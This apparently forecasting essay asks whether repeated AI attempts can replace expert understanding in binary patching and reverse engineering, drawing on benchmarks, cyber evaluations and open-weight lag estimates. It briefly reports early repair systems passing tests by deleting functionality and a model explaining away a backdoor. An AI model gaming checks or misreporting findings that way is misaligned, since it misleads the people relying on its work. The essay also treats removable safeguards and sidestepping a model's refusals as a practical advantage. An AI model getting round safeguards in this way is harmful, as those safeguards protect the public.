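For compiled code, the argument is that an expert's understanding mainly reduces the number of things to try. If attempts are cheap enough, a system that tries 10,000 edits can produce the same patched file as an expert who needed one. A forecaster would then need to know only how many attempts a task takes and how fast the price of an attempt is falling.

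Blind search would not get far beyond one-byte edits, though. A 500-kilobyte file allows about 128 million of them. At 1,000 tests a second, a computer could try them all in a day and a half, including the one that repairs the faulty length check. Trying every pair of one-byte edits would take over 250,000 years. Heelan accepts that search needs a model that can interpret results and decide sensibly what to try next, so even on this view, search requires some understanding.

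### The case for understanding

Long before trying all 128 million edits, the computer would probably find one that makes the program reject every name. That edit would pass a test that uses only a 64-character name. A better test would also use shorter names, but somebody has to think of adding them.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that an imperfect checker limits how much repeated attempts can help. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, more attempts don't make it stricter, so some of the accepted answers will be wrong however much computing power is available.

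The objection is especially strong for patches. The length-check repair, for example, could break a feature that relies on unterminated 64-byte blocks. An engineer has to know that the feature exists to write a test for it, and needs the same knowledge to make the change safely. On this view, search moves the need for understanding from the person writing the patch to the person writing the tests.

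### What a checker's mistakes cost

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, the checker accepts every right answer, and it accepts a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. If the system keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

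Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer. If it also accepts 1% of wrong answers, the accepted answer is right 92% of the time. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers, that falls to 36%. The search also ends sooner at the higher error rate, after an average of 3.6 attempts instead of 9.2, so it looks more successful.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the formula for a system that makes a limited number of attempts, N, and then picks one of the accepted answers at random. If the checker accepts every right answer, the chance of picking a right one is the expression above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt. The table uses the same invented p of 10%.

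| Attempts | Perfect checker | f = 1% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 34% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 63% | 34% |
| 50 | 99% | 91% | 36% |
| No limit | 100% | 92% | 36% |

With four attempts, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers is about as good as a perfect one. The difference appears only after many attempts, so a checker that does well in a small trial can still ruin a longer search by accepting a wrong answer.

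A checker can also reject right answers, which is usually less harmful than accepting wrong ones. Byte-for-byte matching rejects a lot of working code but accepts almost no wrong code, so an agent can keep trying indefinitely and still trust a match.

The formula also shows that a model with better understanding can use a weaker checker. For 99% of accepted answers to be right, a model with a p of 10% needs a checker that accepts about one wrong answer in 900, while a model with a p of 90% needs one that accepts one in 11. If p falls to 1%, a checker with an f of 1% gives accepted answers that are right only half the time. With the same checker, search is therefore less reliable on hard tasks, which is where a system most needs it.

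Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short Python problems. They accepted answers that passed each problem's ordinary tests, then used a larger hidden set of tests to find out which accepted answers were correct. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. It could be zero for a weak model whose wrong answers did more harm than its right answers did good.

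The earlier study used models that are now old, and most of the effect it found came from problems with poor tests. But on three sets of coding problems, Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong answers were more likely to pass the checker. Stronger models still did better overall in the earlier study because they gave fewer wrong answers.

### Four attempts at SRE-Bench

The reverse-engineering results allow a direct test of whether repeated attempts are enough. In SRE-Bench's unconstrained setting, Spence and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 55.8% of binaries on a single attempt and 68.7% at least once in four attempts. If all binaries were equally hard and attempts were independent, the four-attempt figure would have been 1 − (1 − 0.558)⁴, or about 96%.

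The model solved every network-protocol and file-format binary at least once. The 82 binaries it never solved were 48 games, 33 malware samples and one firmware program. Calculating separately for each of the five designs gives a prediction of 76%, so differences between designs explain about three quarters of the gap. Differences within a design, such as the programming language, probably explain much of the rest.

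Repetition therefore helped most where the model already had a good chance and much less where it kept missing something. Four failures don't prove that the model can't solve a task, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails four times in a row about two thirds of the time. With more attempts, the model would surely have solved some of the 82. But a forecast that assumed independent attempts would have been far too optimistic, even with a perfect grader to pick out the right answers.

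The same thing happens in other fields. In Iyengar's example, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved 27% of a set of 128 mathematics problems on average. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have had a 96% chance of solving each one at least once in ten tries, but the success rates on individual problems implied an average chance of 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Switching to a second model, Gemma-7B, would have helped less than one might hope, because it struggled with mostly the same problems.

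Without a grader, the system must also recognise the right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated attempts, warned that a checker must find a "needle in the haystack" when only one attempt in a hundred is right. Choosing the most common answer fails in such cases. On the same mathematics problems, Iyengar reports that this method's score stayed near 43% while the share of problems with at least one right answer reached 98%. Adding more AI judges may not help either, since a third of the wrong answers in another mathematics test fooled at least six of eight judges.

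On SRE-Bench, making each attempt longer worked better than making more attempts. The table compares four attempts at a lower effort setting with one at the maximum setting, using the average output per attempt that Spence and colleagues report.

| Model and method | Binaries solved | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, four attempts at high effort | 23.3% | 284,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt at maximum effort | 55.8% | 242,000 |
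| GPT-6 Astra, four attempts at medium effort | 90.1% | 137,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt at maximum effort | 88.0% | 70,000 |

The scores for four attempts, unlike those for one, also rely on the assumption that somebody can pick the right answer. Longer attempts may do better because an agent can build on what it has already learned about a program, whereas each new attempt starts from nothing.

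Using a better model helped more than adding attempts or effort. One attempt by Astra at medium effort solved 72.2% of binaries with about 34,000 output tokens. Four attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort solved fewer and used 28 times as many tokens. A forecaster who had projected GPT-5.6 Sol's results using only the falling price of computing would not have predicted Astra's result.

### Larger token budgets

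Other security tests give stronger evidence that search can replace understanding. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus changed only its token budget, from 2 million to 10 million, on the tasks it had failed.

Lyptus reran only the failures, so some of the increase must come from the second attempt. If the two attempts were independent and success fell with task length as in the earlier METR example (β = 0.86), a second attempt at the old budget would have raised the horizon to about 8.6 hours. The SRE-Bench results suggest that attempts are far from independent, so the effect of a second attempt was probably much smaller. Still, the 10.5-hour horizon combines the effects of the second attempt and the larger budget.

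The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, far less than a day of an expert's time.

Even with steady gains per doubling, however, the number of tokens required grows quickly. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens. The number of tokens used per success also starts to rise at some point, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already taken a wrong turn.

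AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated attacks against computer networks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. In May 2026 AISI added that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million, especially for recent models. But better models again improved performance more than bigger budgets did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of a 32-step attack, while Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8.

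These gains came on tasks with very good checkers. In AISI's security tests, models learned whether they had succeeded, according to McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On five tests outside security, they compared models that received this information with models that had to judge for themselves. Being able to submit again helped on all five. Being told whether an answer was right mattered most on two, which covered expert exam questions and changes to real software. The software test is the closest of the five to binary patching, where such feedback is rarely available.

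### Where agents get stuck

The best evidence for the understanding side comes from *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, September 2026), which ran nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from past contests. It recorded how far each run got through eight stages, from identifying the file type to submitting the answer. Simple rules detected stages such as running a disassembler. For stages that require comprehension, an AI judge had to cite evidence from the run without being told whether the run had succeeded. A human expert agreed with the judge on 53 of 60 decisions.

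On the harder puzzles, successful and failed runs looked much alike until the agent had to recognise the program's main algorithm.

| Stage | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the relevant branches | 54% | 54% |
| Recognised the main algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Stated what a valid input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
| Built a tool to compute the answer | 81% | 54% |

Failed runs also tended to repeat commands and reread the same code, while successful ones went on to write a tool. Benkraouda and colleagues tried to turn failures into successes by raising the budget from $3 to $5, allowing more rounds of planning, or telling the agent not to give up. Each change worked on only 10 to 15% of the failures it targeted. They conclude that the agents had hit a "competence wall" and were not simply short of resources.

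The first part of that conclusion is more convincing than the second. Going from $3 to $5 is less than one doubling, while AISI tried budgets many times larger, so AISI's results would also lead us to expect only a small improvement. The newest models *Reveree* tested were Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. In SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose almost tenfold when it used about eight times as many tokens, so at least one later model could get past a similar barrier by working longer. *Reveree* also ran each model only once per puzzle in each configuration, so some of the rescued runs may have succeeded by luck.

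The comparison of stages doesn't prove that a lack of comprehension caused the failures either, because the failed runs were mostly on harder puzzles. Full comprehension wasn't always necessary, since the judge found that about half of the successful runs on the harder puzzles never stated what a valid input had to satisfy. On the easier puzzles, failed runs showed more comprehension than successful ones, probably because agents often found a shortcut or remembered the answer. These results fit what the search side would expect, because a puzzle accepts the right answer however the agent got it.

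Comprehension also affects repairs to source code. In *VulnRepairEval*, repairs most often failed because the model changed the wrong part of the program. A checker can reject such a patch but can't identify the code that needs to change.

### Which tasks have strong checkers

Reverse-engineering tasks differ greatly in how well a program can check the result.

| Task | Automatic check | What the check can miss |
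|---|---|---|
| Find a password or a crashing input | run the program | very little |
| Rebuild a function for its original compiler | compare the bytes | misleading names and awkward code |
| Write a decompressor | restore files made by the original compressor | features that no test file uses |
| Communicate with a server or device | watch its replies | mistakes that produce no reply |
| Clean up after malware | compare the system before and after | effects that appear only later |
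| Patch a flaw | rerun the triggering input and the tests | other triggers and untested features |
| Explain what a program is for | none | |
| Show that a program has no backdoor | none | |

For the first three tasks, search can replace much of the need for understanding, and fuzzers have found crashing inputs that way for years. Search is a weaker substitute when checking for backdoors, because an agent can prove that a backdoor exists by using it but has no comparable way to prove that there is none.

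Patches fall in between because one half of the work is much easier to check than the other. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes an automatic repair system that requires a patched program to compile, withstand known triggers, and pass its functional tests. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch that passes such checks "plausible" and warns that it may still be wrong. Such a patch could, for example, hide the symptom by removing an important function.

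Early repair systems searched for any patch that passed the tests, and deleting code was often the easiest way to pass them. *PAGENT* (2025) cites a review of three of these systems, which found that only a small fraction of their patches were correct and that most simply deleted functionality. Later tools were better but still unreliable. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a finding that they produced testable patches for about 20% of real flaws, and that about 44% of those patches fixed the flaw without breaking anything. That works out to a good patch for about 9% of flaws.

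Better checkers would help. *PAGENT* mentions FixCheck, which combines random tests with a language model and found problems in 62% of incorrect patches. If 44% of patches are right and a checker misses 38% of the wrong ones, the formula implies that 67% of accepted patches will be right. This is a rough guide because the two figures come from different sets of patches, but it suggests that even a useful checker can let through too many bad patches for anyone to install the accepted ones without further review.

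The original binary can also be part of the checker. A tester can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and look for differences. After the length-check repair, only inputs of exactly 64 bytes should behave differently. If one of the tests uses the feature with the unterminated block, the comparison will show another difference. Somebody then has to decide whether that difference is a mistake or part of the repair, and they can't rely on the old binary for this because it contains the fault.

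A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, so it doesn't depend on someone remembering to test each one. For this reason, Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as free of false acceptances. But a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, so in Assured Micropatching an engineer still has to specify which of the original software's functions the patch must preserve.

Heelan points out that search is also limited by mistakes that end it. An agent can try thousands of patches on a copy of a program, but the owner of an old factory controller may have no copy of the machinery it runs. If the only realistic test is on the working machine, a bad patch could stop production or cause damage, so the first attempt has to be very nearly right.

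## Forecasts still open in December 2026

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of the date when AI will patch binaries as well as an expert. The closest open forecasts are about rewriting source code, writing new programs, general hacking ability, and when the public will be able to download models as capable as today's best.

### Rewriting a large C program in Rust

In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, published on 30 December, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave an 80% chance that by the end of 2028 AI could "perform a security-focused C-to-Rust rewrite of a major open-source codebase". Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects most code that could read or write the wrong part of memory, as the program with the faulty length check does. Ren and Khoja say they are "willing to place" this probability, but they name no stake, so they are not offering a bet.

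The question resolves as yes if an AI system completely rewrites a well-established open-source C project of more than 500,000 lines. The new version must pass all the project's existing automated tests, and after several months the open-source community must mostly agree that it still does what the original did. The rule doesn't specify how much human help is allowed, or whether those months must end before 2029. It also has no security requirement. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe", which permits operations that the compiler can't check, so a rewrite that used unsafe code throughout could qualify without being much safer than the original.

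AI has already rewritten programs of this size from other languages. Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work (Bun, 2026). The Rust rewrite took 11 days, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it had an interest in the project's success.

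GitHub used AI, with human review, to move more than 800,000 lines of its Copilot coding assistant from TypeScript to Rust in about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Google did start from C when it used AI to replace code in giflib, but that image library is far too small to qualify. Google used fuzzing to compare the old and new versions, but the AI's translations still needed continuing human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

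These cases make 80% look too low, if anything. Zig, like C, leaves memory management largely to the programmer, so Bun is a fairly close precedent. There are also two years left. The main risk is that nobody will finish a suitable rewrite and maintain it long enough for users to judge it. Linux, Android and Git are keeping their C and adding Rust beside it, according to Botmonster Tech. A rewrite of one of these projects could count without its maintainers' approval, but fewer people would attempt one that the maintainers had rejected.

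Microsoft has a more ambitious target but no published probability of reaching it. Galen Hunt said in a December 2025 job advertisement, reproduced in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, that his goal was to "eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030". He wanted one engineer to convert a million lines a month. Bun's 11-day project ran at a rate of about 1.5 million lines a month and GitHub's at about 240,000, though neither figure is per engineer.

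A successful C-to-Rust rewrite would be encouraging but indirect evidence that AI can patch binaries. It would show that AI can change all the code in a large program without breaking features in ways that tests or users would notice. But the AI would start with readable source and a test suite, and someone patching an unfamiliar binary may have neither. Ren and Khoja don't discuss binaries, so this comparison is an inference.

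Their forecasts also include an 85% chance that hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, will be more or less fixed by the end of 2028. This forecast would resolve as yes if, for example, AI could reliably cite internet sources. There are no such sources for an unfamiliar binary, so AI could meet that standard and still explain away a backdoor, as Opus 4.6 did in BinaryAudit.

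Ren and Khoja were too cautious about at least one earlier date. They gave a 90% chance that by March 2027 agents would complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 passed that mark within about two months.

### Questions on forecasting sites

Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, and Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, appear to have no question on reverse engineering, decompilation or binary patching. The nearest open questions are broader. A patching question would be hard to settle because no public test compares AI patches for binaries with experts' patches.

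| Site | Wording | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | "a system with comparable cyber capabilities to Mythos will be widely available" | end of 2026 | 90% in June 2026 |
| Manifold | "will AI surpass all living humans in coding ability by January 2027?" | January 2027 | 8% in June 2026 |
| Manifold | "'reasonably' bug-free code of >= 10k LOC from a natural language specification" | end of 2029 | 80% in July 2025 |
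| Metaculus | "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines before 2030" | before 2030 | 95% in September 2025 |

The question with the nearest deadline, Manifold's *Stephen Casper*, resolves as yes if experts, benchmarks or industry consensus widely recognise an available system as comparable to Mythos as it was in April 2026 at finding flaws, writing attacks and carrying out operations. A yes looks very likely. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work at Anthropic, a competitor, but they were crediting a rival with an ability that Anthropic had claimed to have first.

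The coding question is much harder to satisfy. Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* requires an agent that can replace any human developer in all their technical work, including designing and monitoring systems. Accrue's *Markets by Richard Branman* lists the probability as 8%, from 54 traders. Some developers maintain compiled code, so a yes would imply that AI could patch binaries, but a no would be very weak evidence that it couldn't, because it might have failed at some other part of a developer's job.

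The other two questions derive from, or closely resemble, a prediction by the AI critic Gary Marcus that AI would still be unable to write such programs reliably in 2029. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* resolves by its creator's personal judgment, and includes "reasonably" because nobody can test whether a program is completely free of bugs. The Metaculus question, which appears beside LordNPython (2023) in *When will a free and public AI be able to write*, has a higher probability despite its stricter wording. Forecasters may have expected a lenient judge, or the two sites may attract different people.

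Ten thousand lines is shorter than the average SRE-Bench program, and a new program has no old behaviour to preserve. Both questions are therefore about easier work than patching a large binary, at least in that respect.

### When a downloadable model might match Astra

Another forecast concerns how long downloadable models, also called open-weight models, will take to catch up with GPT-6 Astra. The version of GPT-6 Astra available to customers refused many of SRE-Bench's tasks, so a downloadable model with the same ability would make a large practical difference. Anyone could run it on their own computers, and its developer couldn't withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards.

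AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in security work. On 70 short tasks, some of them in reverse engineering, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On simulated network attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. In October, Barry reported a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

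The last column of this table adds the lag to Astra's release date of 3 September 2026 to calculate when a downloadable equivalent would appear if the lag stays constant. None of the sources makes that forecast.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag | Date for a match with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | short tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 |
| Lyptus, spring 2026 | time horizons in security work | 5.7 months | late February 2027 |
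| Epoch AI, October 2026 | a combined security score | 6 to 7 months | March to April 2027 |

The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder. It equals Lyptus's doubling time since 2024, so the best downloadable model would have had about half the time horizon of the best closed one.

Epoch's estimate may slightly overstate the lag for this purpose. It compares GLM-5.3 with models from six to seven months before October, but GLM-5.3 was already out by mid-September, when a US government centre published an assessment of it. Measuring between the models' release dates would shorten the lag by at least a month.

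The scores behind Epoch's estimate lead to a similar date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give 157 for GPT-5.4 in March, 171 for Astra and 160 for the downloadable GLM-5.3. The closed models therefore gained 14 points in about six months. At that pace, a downloadable model would gain the 11 points needed to match Astra in a little under five months, which is early February 2027 if counted from mid-September. This also assumes that downloadable models improve as fast as closed ones, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

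Downloadable models trail closed models by less in general ability than in security. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index 64 days after Fable 5.1's release. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched the best closed model of June on three new simulated attacks. Kimi's weights were released in November, about five months after that model, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same.

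### Why the calculated date may be wrong

Moonshot's choices may explain some of the difference between Kimi's two lags. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only a small part of the improvement. If other developers make deeper cuts, or stop publishing their best models, downloadable models could fall further behind. It is less clear how much such cuts would affect reverse engineering, which defenders also need.

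The estimates also average over many security skills, and the lag may be longer for reverse engineering. The two downloadable models in SRE-Bench's public setting solved almost nothing, and even Claude Fable 5.1, which Kimi matched on general ability, was far behind Astra there. If the average lag stays constant, a model could therefore match Astra at web attacks and still be much worse with binaries.

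Public tests may make downloadable models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Doubling the lag of four to seven months would move the date to between May and November 2027. That correction may be too large for AISI's estimate, since AISI used its own tests. Some private testers also access downloadable models through outside companies that may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

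A match could also come early. AISI found that the lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months seen in models released between January and September 2025, and thought its testing slightly underestimated the downloadable models. These models are also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so a user could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Where a good checker exists, the extra attempts might make up for some missing ability.

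If Astra refuses someone's requests, a downloadable model that can solve some of those tasks would be the better choice for them, even if it doesn't match Astra overall. Such a model could exist before January.

### Shorter and longer timelines

Forecasters disagree by a decade or more about AI in general. None of the positions below mentions binary patching, so their implications for it are inferences.

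In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought forward his earlier forecast and now expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Taken literally, this means AI will probably match experts at patching binaries by 2030. But progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about patching, because mathematicians have proof checkers and patches are much harder to check.

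The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate from late November, Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. That estimate implies at least a 20% chance that AI will match experts at patching binaries before 2029. Even without an explosion, patching could be automated well before 2040, because full automation requires AI to do the hardest jobs and patching may not be one of them. Expert-level patching in 2029, for example, would be consistent with both Erdil's and Patel's forecasts for AI in general.

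In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. That distinction matters more here than either date. A small test by Epoch AI fits this view. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, with one attempt per task. The leading closed models did best at well-defined jobs such as coding, and fell short where they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results.

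In binary patching, a test can confirm that the reported fault is gone, but deciding which old behaviour the patch must preserve takes judgement. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, agents will produce patches that pass the available tests well before engineers can trust those patches without a long review. Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than AI improves, so the owner of a factory controller might keep requiring months of testing for years after AI has learned to write the patch correctly.
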